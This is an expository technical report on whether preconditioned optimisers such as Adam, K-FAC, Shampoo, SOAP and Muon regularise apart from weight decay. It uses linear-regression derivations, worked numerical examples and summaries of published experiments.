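# Do preconditioned optimisers regularise? Separating their effect from weight decay

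## Optimisers, weight decay and what it means to regularise

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts on a set of training examples. The optimiser is the rule for adjusting the weights. At each step it takes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and returns a change to the weights. Plain gradient descent moves the weights directly against the gradient. A preconditioned optimiser first multiplies the gradient by a matrix, which lengthens the step in some directions and shortens it in others.

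Most people who switch to a preconditioned optimiser want speed. *SOAP* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) needed over 40% fewer iterations than AdamW, the standard optimiser, to train language models of 360 and 660 million parameters with large batches. But changing the optimiser can also change the weights that training reaches, and so how well the model does on unseen data. When the model does better on that data, people say that the optimiser regularises.

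The difficulty is that nearly every such run also uses weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights. Weight decay is itself the most familiar regulariser, and its effect depends on the optimiser. In *OmniOpt*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) survey more than a hundred optimisers and treat convergence and generalisation as separate objectives. They also warn that the conclusions of recent language-model comparisons can change with weight decay, tuning budget, model scale and training length.

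### The update rules

Write $w$ for the weights as one long vector, $g$ for the gradient, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $P$ for the preconditioner. Then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, P_t\, g_t .$$

With $P = I$ this is gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when the gradient comes from a random batch of examples. Any other $P$ corresponds to a different way of measuring the length of a step. *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?* (Frans, Abbeel and Levine, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between lowering the loss and keeping the step $d$ short, where a matrix $M$ determines how length is measured. Minimising $g^\top d + \frac{1}{2\eta} d^\top M d$ gives $d = -\eta M^{-1} g$, so the preconditioner is $P = M^{-1}$.

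For the natural gradient, the distance is the change in the model's predictions. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, describe it as the direction that changes the objective most per unit of change in the model, where the KL divergence (a standard gauge of how far apart two probability distributions are) measures the change. The matrix that does this locally is the Fisher information matrix,

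$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p(y|x,w)\; \nabla \log p(y|x,w)^\top\big],$$

with the labels $y$ drawn from the model's own predictions, and $P = F^{-1}$.

$F$ is too large to invert for a large network. K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse proposed, keeps one block per layer and approximates it as a Kronecker product $A \otimes S$, a large matrix built from two small ones. $A$ averages the outer products of the layer's inputs, and $S$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so for a layer whose gradient is the matrix $G$, the step becomes $-\eta\, S^{-1} G A^{-1}$. K-FAC also needs damping, a multiple of the identity added to the curvature matrix before inversion, which Martens and Grosse call non-optional for methods of this kind. Heavy damping pushes $P$ towards a multiple of the identity, which makes K-FAC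 behave much like gradient descent.

Shampoo builds its two small matrices from the gradients alone. Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, accumulate $L_t = L_{t-1} + G_tG_t^\top$ and $R_t = R_{t-1} + G_t^\top G_t$ and then step by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, L^{-1/4}\, G\, R^{-1/4},$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change to the layer's weight matrix and $L$, $G$ and $R$ are the current matrices.

For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a full preconditioner would have a trillion entries, while $L$ and $R$ together have two million. Later implementations often use a power of 1/2 where the original has 1/4, so "Shampoo" in a results table can refer to different choices of $P$.

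Adam, by far the most common of these methods, uses a diagonal $P$. It keeps running averages $m$ of the gradient and $v$ of its elementwise square, and moves each weight by $-\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, after a small correction because both averages start at zero. The diagonal entries of $P$ are therefore $1/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, and they act on the averaged gradient. SOAP runs Adam in rotated coordinates. It rotates the gradient to $Q_L^\top G\, Q_R$, where $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ contain the eigenvectors of Shampoo's two matrices, applies Adam and rotates the result back. Vyas and colleagues point out that SOAP reduces to Adam if both rotations are fixed to the identity.

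Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced for the hidden layers of neural networks, starts from a momentum matrix $M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$. The singular value decomposition $M_t = U\Sigma V^\top$ splits this matrix into directions ($U$ and $V$) and strengths (the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$). Muon throws the strengths away:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U V^\top, \qquad UV^\top = (M_tM_t^\top)^{-1/2} M_t .$$

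If the singular values of $M_t$ are 10, 1 and 0.1, those of the update are all 1. The right-hand form shows that Muon too is a preconditioned method, with $P = (MM^\top)^{-1/2}$ acting on the momentum. It is also closely related to Shampoo. Without Shampoo's running sums, $L = GG^\top$ and $R = G^\top G$, and Frans and colleagues show that $L^{-1/4} G R^{-1/4}$ then equals $UV^\top$.

Ideally, Muon would set every nonzero singular value to one, but the code only approximates this. It scales the matrix to unit norm and then applies five rounds of the Newton–Schulz iteration. Each round maps every singular value $x$ to $3.4445x - 4.7750x^3 + 2.0315x^5$ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. A value of 1 goes to 0.70, then 1.11, then 0.72, so the results hover around one. A singular value that is 0.001 after scaling ends at about 0.5. Muon's updates still have much more even singular values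 than those of SOAP or Adam. Frans and colleagues logged the ratio of the largest singular value to the average one during training and found it close to 1 for Muon, between 2 and 3 for SOAP and around 12 for Adam.

Muon's step is a normalised update, meaning that a rule fixes its size regardless of the size of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by 100 leaves $UV^\top$ unchanged. Sign descent, which moves every weight up or down by the same amount, has this property exactly, and Adam nearly has it. The fixed size does depend on the shape of the matrix. A full-rank $m \times n$ update has $\min(m,n)$ singular values of one spread over $mn$ entries, so its root-mean-square entry is $1/\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) multiply the update by $0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ to cancel this dependence on shape and bring the root-mean-square entry into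 the range they measured for AdamW, about 0.2 to 0.4. Muon trains only the weight matrices of hidden layers, so part of any "Muon model", including its embeddings and biases, is trained by an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW.

### Two things called weight decay

There are two ways to pull weights towards zero, and the literature long used one name for both. An L2 penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss. Its gradient is $\lambda w$, which joins the gradient of the loss and passes through the preconditioner with it. Decoupled weight decay leaves the loss alone and shrinks the weights directly:

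$$\text{L2 penalty:}\quad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta P_t (g_t + \lambda w_t) = (I - \eta\lambda P_t)\,w_t - \eta P_t g_t$$

$$\text{decoupled decay:}\quad w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta P_t g_t$$

The two lines are identical when $P = I$. In general, a penalty with coefficient $\lambda'$ reproduces a decay of $\lambda$ only if $\lambda' P w = \lambda w$ for every $w$, which requires $P$ to be a multiple of the identity. This is the argument behind a proposition in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which gave AdamW (Adam with decoupled decay) its name. That paper's formula does not multiply the decay by the learning rate $\eta$, so even for SGD the decay coefficient must be divided by $\eta$ to give the matching penalty coefficient. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that momentum alone also breaks the match, because the penalty's gradient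 then remains in the running average.

Under Adam, an L2 penalty and decoupled weight decay can shrink the same weight by very different amounts. Suppose two weights both equal 1, and Adam's denominator $\sqrt{v}$ is 10 for one and 0.1 for the other. Treating those denominators as given, the L2 penalty shrinks the first by $0.1\,\eta\lambda$ and the second by $10\,\eta\lambda$, so the weight with the larger gradients shrinks a hundred times less. Decoupled decay shrinks both by $\eta\lambda$. In a fully normalised update, the L2 penalty cannot lengthen the step and can only change its direction. The change depends on the size of the gradient, so multiplying the loss by 100 makes the penalty a hundred times weaker relative to the loss, while decoupled decay is unaffected.

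Loshchilov and Hutter trained image classifiers with Adam and found about 15% lower test error, in relative terms, with decoupled decay than with an L2 penalty. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) compared the two methods under SGD, Adam and K-FAC on the CIFAR image datasets, and decoupled decay did better wherever they differed.

Decoupled decay has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to study $P$ by itself. Suppose $P$ is fixed, symmetric and invertible. A term $\frac{\lambda}{2} w^\top P^{-1} w$ in the loss has gradient $\lambda P^{-1}w$, and the preconditioner turns that into exactly $\lambda w$. So decoupled decay under $P$ is a penalty after all, but on a norm that $P$ itself defines. Zhang and colleagues make this observation and add that it holds only approximately for Adam or K-FAC, whose preconditioners move during training.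 Even so, an experimenter who swaps Adam for K-FAC and leaves decoupled decay on has changed two things: the path that training takes and the penalty that it pays. With an L2 penalty the objective does stay the same, but the preconditioner then governs how fast each weight feels the pull, which matters in any run that stops before it has converged. (The next section works out where each version comes to rest in linear regression.)

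The documentation for PyTorch's *Muon* gives an algorithm with decoupled decay but labels the coefficient "weight decay (L2 penalty)" in the parameter list. The default is 0.1, so decay is on unless the user switches it off. The page's sample code runs Muon with a learning rate of 0.02 and the default decay, and uses AdamW for the remaining parameters with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.01. At each step, decay therefore shrinks the weights under Muon by a fraction of 0.002 and those under AdamW by 0.000003, nearly 700 times less.

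Setting the same $\lambda$ everywhere does not hold weight decay constant either. The advice in Muon's own repository is to keep a tuned AdamW's hyperparameters and retune only the learning rate. When Frans and colleagues instead tuned every optimiser separately on a 162-million-parameter language model, the best decay coefficient was 1.0 for Adam, 0.316 for SOAP, 0.1 for Muon and 3.162 for Signum, a form of sign descent. The best learning rates also differed. Assuming that their code multiplies the decay by the learning rate, as AdamW implementations usually do, the shrinkage per step was between about 0.0005 and 0.001 for all four. PSGD, another matrix method in the same comparison, was an exception and did best with almost no decay. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) also argues that the product of learning rate and decay sets the norm at which the weights level off, and therefore how fast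 they turn, which a later section discusses in terms of the effective learning rate. In its main result, the paper attributes most of the gain reported for a new decay schedule in Muon to a baseline that had not had the same tuning.

### Three meanings of "regularises"

The word covers at least three claims, and papers slide between them.

One sense in which an optimiser can regularise is that its model reaches a lower test loss than another optimiser's at equal training loss. Such a difference would be a sign of implicit bias, which is an optimiser's preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers with SGD at large and small learning rates and ended with the same training loss and the same weight norm, yet different test error. Neither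 the fit nor the size of the weights explains this difference, so the path taken during training must have mattered. The experiment varied the learning rate and not the preconditioner $P$, but it shows that implicit bias can affect test error.

Another claim is that the generalisation gap, test loss minus training loss, is smaller. At equal training loss this is the same claim as before, but at unequal training loss it can mean very little. Suppose model A has a training loss of 0.50 and a test loss of 0.80, while model B stopped early with a training loss of 0.60 and a test loss of 0.85. B has the smaller gap but is the worse model. A faster optimiser tends to produce a better model with a wider gap, perhaps with a training loss of 0.40 and a test loss of 0.75. Someone could call either of these models "more regularised" than A, but we can't tell from either pair of numbers what the test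 loss would have been at a training loss of 0.50.

The third claim is that the model transfers better to a new task, or performs better when the inputs shift or carry noise. Models with matching test losses can still differ in these ways, because the test set comes from the same source as the training set and does not show how the network behaves on other data. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares how well models pretrained with Muon and with AdamW fine-tune. As the title states, which optimiser does better depends on the amount of pretraining data. A transfer result from a single scale of pretraining is therefore weak evidence for a general property of $P$.

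### One pass or many

Whether a generalisation gap can open depends on how often the model is trained on each example. In one-pass training every batch is new, so the current weights do not depend on the examples in the next batch. The loss on that batch, measured before the update, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the test loss, and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the test loss's gradient. Measuring the loss again on examples the model has already used does show a small gap, since each leaves some trace in the weights, but the usual training curve does not include it. Once the data repeat, the training loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the test loss. From the second pass on, the weights already carry information about each example, and the loss on it can fall because the network has memorised it.

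D'Angelo and colleagues show the transition in a single experiment. They trained a ResNet18 on subsets of an image dataset ranging from 10,000 to 5 million examples. They held the total amount of training fixed, so the number of passes fell from 500 to one as the subsets grew. With many passes, the networks reached zero training error with or without weight decay, but decay still lowered the test error. With one pass, the gap between training and test error vanished, and decay made training somewhat faster and accuracy slightly better. For language models, which mostly train on close to one pass, they conclude that decay has no regularising effect and acts through the effective learning rate. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) takes the same view of pretraining, that decay steadies the run and lowers the final loss.

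Muon originally had no weight decay, and it was added to limit the growth of the weights rather than to prevent overfitting. When Liu and colleagues trained a model of 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), Muon without decay pulled ahead early, but some of its weights then grew very large and the advantage faded. With decoupled decay, Muon ended with a lower validation loss than both plain Muon and AdamW. Liu and colleagues were also partly worried about numerical precision, because weights and layer outputs were outgrowing the range in which the 16-bit number format is precise.

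The evidence on weight decay in one-pass training is mixed. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that weight decay brought no benefit to one-billion-parameter models trained on 96 billion tokens, each seen once, and that removing it sped up convergence. When the models made 96 passes over one billion tokens, decay gave better results at the end of training. Timing may explain some of the disagreement. D'Angelo and colleagues cite an earlier observation that decay helps Adam on language models only after about 80% of the run, and Liu and colleagues' curves also cross late in training.

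If training and test loss are nearly equal in one-pass training, then two models with equal training loss also have nearly equal test loss, whichever preconditioner $P$ produced them. A lower test loss for SOAP or Muon in such a run means that the optimiser reduced the training loss further, which is useful but is not regularisation. Two models with equal training loss can then be distinguished only by their transfer and robustness.

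Training on repeated data leaves more room for an optimiser to regularise, though perhaps less than one would expect. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compares networks trained on a finite, reused dataset with the same networks trained on unlimited fresh examples. In realistic settings the two had similar test performance, so a network that learns fast on fresh data also tends to do well on reused data. The difference was larger with small datasets and without data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images). Where the difference is small, an optimiser can improve test results on reused data just by learning faster, and any effect of a bias in $P$ has to appear in addition to that gain.

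A fair test of whether the choice of $P$ changes performance on new data must therefore either switch weight decay off for every optimiser or tune it for each one, because an equal $\lambda$ does not guarantee an equal effect. It must also compare the models at the same training loss. The new data should be fresh examples from the same source if the training data repeat, and other tasks or shifted inputs if they do not.

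## How a preconditioner changes the solution in linear regression

In linear regression, the exact effect of a preconditioner can be derived with a page of algebra, with or without weight decay. The model predicts a label as $x \cdot w$, a weighted sum of the features in $x$. Put the $n$ training examples in the rows of a matrix $X$ and their labels in a vector $y$, and let the loss be $\frac12\|Xw-y\|^2$. If there are fewer weights than examples, the loss normally has a single minimum, and training reaches it with any preconditioner $P$, though the path depends on $P$. If there are more weights than examples, infinitely many $w$ fit the data perfectly, and $P$ determines which of them training finds.

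### Which perfect fit training finds

The gradient is $X^\top(Xw-y)$, so each step adds a vector of the form $PX^\top a$ to the weights, where $a$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per example. If $P$ is fixed and training starts from $w=0$, the weights have this form throughout. Suppose the loss falls to zero. Then $Xw=y$, which fixes $a=(XPX^\top)^{-1}y$ and gives

$$\hat w_P = PX^\top (XPX^\top)^{-1} y .$$

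Now take any other perfect fit $w'$. Since both fit the data, $X(w'-\hat w_P)=0$, and so $(w'-\hat w_P)^\top P^{-1}\hat w_P=(w'-\hat w_P)^\top X^\top a=0$. The two vectors are at right angles when $P^{-1}$ measures length, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$w'^\top P^{-1}w' \;=\; \hat w_P^\top P^{-1}\hat w_P \;+\; (w'-\hat w_P)^\top P^{-1}(w'-\hat w_P).$$

The last term is positive, so $\hat w_P$ has the smallest $P^{-1}$-norm of all perfect fits. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020), the fullest treatment of the linear case, starts from this result.

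Mini-batches and momentum don't change the result, because they only recombine vectors of the same form. Multiplying $P$ by a constant doesn't change it either. If training starts from $w_0 \neq 0$, the same argument leads instead to the perfect fit closest to $w_0$, with distance again measured using $P^{-1}$.

For gradient descent, the norm is the ordinary length of $w$, so the method finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights. For natural gradient descent with this loss, the Fisher matrix is $C=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, the population covariance of the inputs (assuming they average zero), and $P=C^{-1}$. The norm is then $w^\top C w$, the average squared prediction on a new input, so natural gradient descent finds the perfect fit that makes this average smallest.

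### One example worked through

Take two features and a single training example, $x=(2,1)$ with label $y=5$. Let the population covariance be $C=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, so the first feature has twice the standard deviation of the second. Every weight vector $w$ on the line $2w_1+w_2=5$ fits this example exactly.

Gradient descent moves along $x$ until it meets that line at $(2,1)$. Natural gradient moves along $Px=(0.5,1)$ and meets it at $(1.25,\,2.5)$. The larger feature therefore contributes 4 of the label's 5 units under gradient descent and the smaller feature contributes 1, while each contributes 2.5 under natural gradient.

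Whether gradient descent or natural gradient predicts better depends on the true weights $w^*$. The risk, or expected squared error on new inputs, is $(w-w^*)^\top C\,(w-w^*)$. If $w^*=(2,1)$, gradient descent has a risk of 0 and natural gradient has a risk of 4.5. If $w^*=(0.5,4)$, where the smaller feature matters most, gradient descent has a risk of 18 and natural gradient has a risk of 4.5. Both values of $w^*$ are equally consistent with the training example, and the training loss is zero in all four cases. The difference in risk therefore comes from implicit bias, with no contribution from weight decay or a better fit.

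### Where each kind of weight decay comes to rest

Now add decay with coefficient $\lambda$. An L2 penalty under a preconditioner stops moving when $P(\nabla L+\lambda w)=0$, where $L$ is the loss without the penalty. If $P$ is invertible, this means $\nabla L+\lambda w=0$, and $P$ has dropped out. Decoupled decay stops moving when $P\nabla L+\lambda w=0$, and there $P$ stays in. Solving the two conditions gives

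$$\text{L2 penalty:}\quad w = X^\top(XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}y, \qquad\quad \text{decoupled decay:}\quad w = PX^\top(XPX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}y .$$

The first solution is ordinary ridge regression, the textbook method of fitting with a penalty on squared weights. The second is ridge regression with the penalty from the previous section, $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^\top P^{-1}w$. With $\lambda=1$, the worked example ends at these weights:

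| | No decay | L2 penalty | Decoupled decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, $P=I$ | (2, 1) | (1.67, 0.83) | (1.67, 0.83) |
| Natural gradient, $P=C^{-1}$ | (1.25, 2.5) | (1.67, 0.83) | (0.83, 1.67) |

Under the L2 penalty, both optimisers end with the first and second weights in a 2:1 ratio, as in gradient descent's original solution. Under decoupled decay, natural gradient keeps the 1:2 ratio it had without decay. So the preconditioner still affects the solution under decoupled decay, but not when training converges under an L2 penalty.

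Convergence can take a very long time, though. Here, time means the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate. In the worked example with natural gradient and a small L2 penalty, the error on the training example shrinks with a time constant of about 0.5. The weights then move along the line of near-perfect fits, from about $(1.25,\,2.5)$ towards $(2,1)$, with a time constant of $1.6/\lambda$. For $\lambda=0.01$ that is 160, over 300 times as long. A run that stopped at time 20 would have fitted the example almost perfectly but moved only about 12% of the way along the line, so an experimenter could easily mistake its solution for the final one.

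The size of $P$ can also mislead. Doubling $P$ doesn't change where training ends if there is no decay, but with decoupled decay it moves the end point exactly as halving $\lambda$ would. In the bottom right-hand cell of the table, the training loss is 1.39, against 0.35 for gradient descent, because this $P$ happens to make the steps along $x$ shorter. Multiplying $P$ by 2.5 makes the losses equal and moves the natural-gradient solution to $(1.04,\,2.08)$. A matched-loss comparison would use this larger $P$ or a smaller $\lambda$.

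The argument that an L2 penalty erases the preconditioner's effect on the solution relies on the penalised loss having a single minimum. In a deep network the loss has many minima, and the choice of optimiser could still affect which one training reaches, even if training is unlimited.

### When natural gradient generalises better

In the worked example, which optimiser does better depends on the true function. Amari and colleagues ask which does better on average over random data and random true functions. They consider training without weight decay, from zero weights to a perfect fit, and let the numbers of examples $n$ and weights $d$ grow together with the ratio $d/n=\gamma$ fixed above 1. Each label is the true function's value plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The risk is then the sum of the variance, which is the error from fitting the noise, and the bias, which is the error that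 would remain if the labels had no noise.

Natural gradient has the lowest variance of any $P$ in the class they study, equal to $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$ in the limit. Their proof uses random matrix theory, but the minimum-norm property gives a shorter argument that works for any training set. A perfect fit that is linear in the labels can be written as $w=By$, and noise adds $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(B^\top C B)$ to the risk. Column $j$ of $B$ contains the weights that fit a label of 1 on example $j$ and 0 on all the others. The risk from noise is smallest when each column has the smallest possible $w^\top C w$, which is the solution natural gradient finds. An error in one label therefore changes the predictions on other inputs as little as possible.

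By contrast, no single preconditioner always gives the lowest bias. Suppose the true weights are random with covariance $T$. Amari and colleagues prove that $P=T$ gives the lowest bias among preconditioners that share their eigenvectors with $C$. The resulting estimate is the same as in Bayesian regression with noiseless labels and a Gaussian prior with covariance $T$. If the true weights are equally spread over all directions, then $T=I$ and gradient descent is best. If $T=C^{-1}$, natural gradient is best. The problem is then hard because the weights are largest where the inputs vary least, and Amari and colleagues call this case misaligned.

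The single training example $x=(2,1)$ already shows all three effects:

| Contribution to the risk | Gradient descent | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, per unit of noise variance | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Bias when $T=I$ | 1.60 | 2.50 |
| Bias when $T=C^{-1}$ | 1.36 | 1.00 |

With $T=I$, natural gradient has the lower total risk only if the noise variance exceeds 5. The signal (the noise-free label) also has variance 5, so noise would have to make up more than half of the label variance. With misaligned weights, natural gradient has the lower total risk at any noise level.

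For natural gradient, the limiting bias formula reduces to $(1-n/d)$ times the variance of the signal, regardless of the direction of the true weights. With half as many examples as weights, it recovers half the signal, as in the table (2.5 out of 5 and 1 out of 2). Gradient descent recovers more than that share when the signal lies mainly in the high-variance directions and less when it lies in the low-variance ones. Amari and colleagues set $T=C^r$ and find that gradient descent has the lower bias for $r\ge 0$ and natural gradient for $r\le -1$, with a single crossing in between. When $\gamma=2$ and half the eigenvalues of $C$ take one value and half another, the crossing is at $r=-1/2$.

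Misspecification, where the true function contains something the model cannot represent, also favours natural gradient. One example is a dependence on features that nobody recorded. If those features are independent of the recorded ones, the missing part affects training exactly as extra label noise would. Amari and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the missing part was a quadratic function of the inputs.

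A preconditioner between those of gradient descent and natural gradient can outperform both. With $T=I$, moving from gradient descent towards natural gradient lowers the variance and, at least over part of the range, raises the bias, so some mixture is often best. One of the mixtures analysed, $P=(\alpha C+(1-\alpha)I)^{-1}$, is a damped natural gradient. Damping therefore affects regularisation as well as numerical stability. Two runs of the same optimiser with different damping can have different implicit biases, and tuning the damping on validation data amounts to tuning a regulariser.

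### A Fisher matrix from the training sample

All of these advantages belong to the population covariance. An optimiser in practice usually sees only the training examples, and in this setting the substitution removes the effect completely. Take $P=(X^\top X+\delta I)^{-1}$, the inverse of the sample covariance (up to scale) with damping $\delta$. A standard identity gives

$$(X^\top X+\delta I)^{-1}X^\top = X^\top(XX^\top+\delta I)^{-1},$$

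so every step is still a combination of the training inputs, as in gradient descent. Only one perfect fit has that form, and it is gradient descent's. In the worked example $x$ is an eigenvector of $xx^\top$, so this $P$ changes the length of the step and not its direction, and training ends at $(2,1)$. The path to the solution differs when there are several examples, but the destination does not.

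Amari and colleagues estimate the covariance from extra unlabelled inputs to approach the population result. They need more of these inputs than there are weights, and the estimation error falls with the square root of the ratio of inputs to weights. This requirement is hard to meet for a network with millions of weights and no structure that simplifies the estimate.

However, one easy way to break the equivalence is to keep only the diagonal, as Adam does. In the worked example, the diagonal of $xx^\top$ is $(4,1)$, which happens to match the population covariance. Preconditioning with its inverse therefore gives the solution $(1.25,\,2.5)$ from the training example alone. Amari and colleagues suggest that diagonal and Kronecker-factored approximations, such as K-FAC's, may be closer to the population matrix than a full sample estimate because they have fewer numbers to estimate. They leave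 testing this to later work.

Decoupled weight decay also makes gradient descent and the sample-based preconditioner reach different solutions, although they reach the same one without decay. Let $s$ be a singular value of $X$, which measures how strongly the training inputs vary in one direction. Gradient descent with decay multiplies the component of the perfect fit in that direction by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, which shrinks weak directions the most. The sample-based preconditioner with decoupled decay multiplies it by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda(s^2+\delta))$. When the damping $\delta$ is small, this factor is close to $1/(1+\lambda)$ in every direction.

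### A case where adaptive methods fail completely

The best-known argument against preconditioning is a constructed example from Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*. They study Adam and two relatives, AdaGrad and RMSProp, which rescale the gradient in much the same way. The task is to predict a label of $+1$ or $-1$ by least squares. The first feature of every example equals the label, so it is enough to classify every example correctly. The next two features always equal 1 and carry no information. Each positive example also has one feature that is zero for all other examples, and each negative example has five such features.

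Suppose there are 60 positive and 40 negative examples. The initial gradient is proportional to $X^\top y$, whose entries are 100 for the label feature, 20 for each constant feature and $\pm1$ for the private ones. Wilson and colleagues prove that on data like these the gradient keeps those proportions throughout training. The adaptive methods therefore act like a fixed diagonal $P$ that divides each entry by its absolute value, so every weight grows in magnitude at the same rate. The final weights are $0.25$ on the label feature and each constant feature, and $\pm0.25$ on the private features.

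A new example shares only the first three features with the training set. If its label is positive, the prediction is $0.25+0.25+0.25=0.75$. If its label is negative, the prediction is $-0.25+0.25+0.25=0.25$, which is still positive, so the trained model labels all new data positive. Gradient descent fits the training set perfectly, as this model does, but it puts a weight of about 0.97 on the label feature and 0.01 on each constant, and it makes no errors on new data.

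In terms of the bias result, this is an extreme case of a signal aligned with the strong features. The label feature is active in all 100 examples and each private feature in only one, and dividing by the size of the gradient removes that difference. The example proves that a preconditioner can do great harm, but not that preconditioners do so in general. The truth $(0.5,4)$ above is a small example where preconditioning helps.

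The two kinds of weight decay would also have different effects in this example. With a small L2 penalty, an adaptive method that converged would reach the ridge solution, which is close to the gradient descent solution and classifies new data correctly. With decoupled decay, all the active weights shrink by the same factor at each step and stay equal in size, so the model still labels everything positive. Changing the form of weight decay could therefore change whether the optimiser appears to generalise well, even with the same $P$.

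### Whitening, and runs that stop early

In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) argue more broadly against second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss. Whitening linearly transforms the inputs so that the features are uncorrelated and every direction has the same variance. For least squares, Newton's method (which uses the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives as $P$) makes the same predictions at every step as gradient descent on whitened inputs.

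When any model whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction is trained by gradient descent, the inputs affect it only through the dot products between pairs of examples. Whitening changes those dot products. If there are no more examples than features, it turns the matrix of dot products into the identity matrix, which removes the information about which training examples resemble each other.

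This is compatible with the result that a sample-based preconditioner ends at gradient descent's solution, because the dot products between training examples and a *new* input remain available. For a linear model that starts from zero, whitening with the training covariance changes these dot products in a way that exactly compensates for the lost table of dot products between training examples, so the final predictions are identical to those without whitening. Wadia and colleagues note that the final predictions agree when examples outnumber features. The harm in the linear case must come from one of two other sources.

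The whitening transformation can be computed from the training and test inputs together. If there are no more of these inputs than features, whitening makes each test input orthogonal to every training input, so training has no effect on the test predictions. Linear models and small fully connected networks performed at chance level in this set-up. The set-up is unusual, but it explains why the covariance of a modest number of unlabelled inputs cannot replace the population covariance.

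Early stopping, which is common, is the other way a preconditioner can change the solution. Under gradient descent in continuous time, the component of $w$ along an eigenvector of the training covariance with eigenvalue $\mu$ covers a fraction $1-e^{-\mu t}$ of the distance to its final value by time $t$. At $t=1$, a direction with $\mu=4$ is 98% fitted and one with $\mu=0.1$ only 10%. After whitening, every direction is 63% fitted. If the directions with large eigenvalues contain the signal and those with small eigenvalues mostly noise, gradient descent can be stopped after it fits the signal and before it fits most of the noise. Newton's method fits all directions at the same rate, so it has no such stopping point. When Wadia and colleagues trained linear models on image features and stopped each run at its lowest validation error, whitening the data made training faster but test error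 worse.

Early stopping also weakens natural gradient's advantage on noisy labels. Amari and colleagues prove that the variance only grows during training. Stopping early therefore reduces it for every $P$, and gradient descent has more variance to reduce than natural gradient. In their simulations, gradient descent could have the lower risk at the best stopping time even when natural gradient had the lower risk at the end of training. The ranking of the two optimisers can therefore depend on whether they are compared at the best validation checkpoint or at convergence.

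Preconditioning can also help a run that stops early, by getting further in the time available. In a more general regression setting, Amari and colleagues show that a suitably damped natural gradient reaches the best possible rate of error in about $\log n$ steps for $n$ examples, while gradient descent needs a power of $n$. For one moderate choice of their smoothness parameters, the power is $2/3$. With a million examples, ignoring constants, gradient descent would then need on the order of 10,000 steps and natural gradient about 14. Gradient descent eventually reaches the same rate, so the benefit is speed. The right amount of damping depends on how smooth the true function is, which nobody knows in advance.

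*Improving Implicit Regularization of SGD with Preconditioning for Least Square Problems* (Su, Zou and Wu, 2024) finds a related benefit in one-pass training. Plain SGD must keep its learning rate low enough for the high-variance directions, so in a single pass it may barely learn the low-variance ones. Ridge regression on the same examples avoids this problem and sometimes does much better. Su and colleagues prove that one-pass SGD with $P=(\beta C+I)^{-1}$, again a damped natural gradient, can match any ridge solution that generalises, up to a constant factor, if $\beta$ and the learning rate are chosen suitably. The result also holds when $C$ is estimated from unlabelled data.

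In simulations with 200 features, preconditioned SGD matched ridge regression where plain SGD had done worse, and it improved on plain SGD elsewhere. Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because preconditioned SGD has an extra tuned parameter, $\beta$, and reduces to plain SGD when $\beta=0$. Su and colleagues call the effect improved implicit regularisation. In this report's terms, it is closer to faster fitting, because the preconditioner corrects directions that plain SGD had left unlearned.

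### Checks on neural networks

Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so these results are at best a guide to how they behave. Amari and colleagues tested whether the results hold for two-layer networks trained to imitate a "teacher" network on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100,000 unlabelled images. They recorded the test error once the training error had fallen below 0.2% of its starting value, which is close to a matched-loss comparison.

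The three predictions held. Adding noise to the teacher's outputs raised gradient descent's test error faster than natural gradient's. Natural gradient also had lower test error when the teacher was a deep network trained for a long time, which a two-layer student cannot fully represent. Misalignment was created by moving the teacher away from the student's starting weights, mainly in directions where the student's Fisher matrix was small. Natural gradient again had lower test error once the misalignment was strong enough. With fewer unlabelled images in the Fisher estimate, natural gradient's results moved closer to gradient descent's, as the linear theory implies.

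These tests used small networks and artificial targets. On CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, natural gradient did worse than gradient descent at every noise level when each run was stopped at its best point. Amari and colleagues say the effect of misalignment under early stopping is hard to observe on real data.

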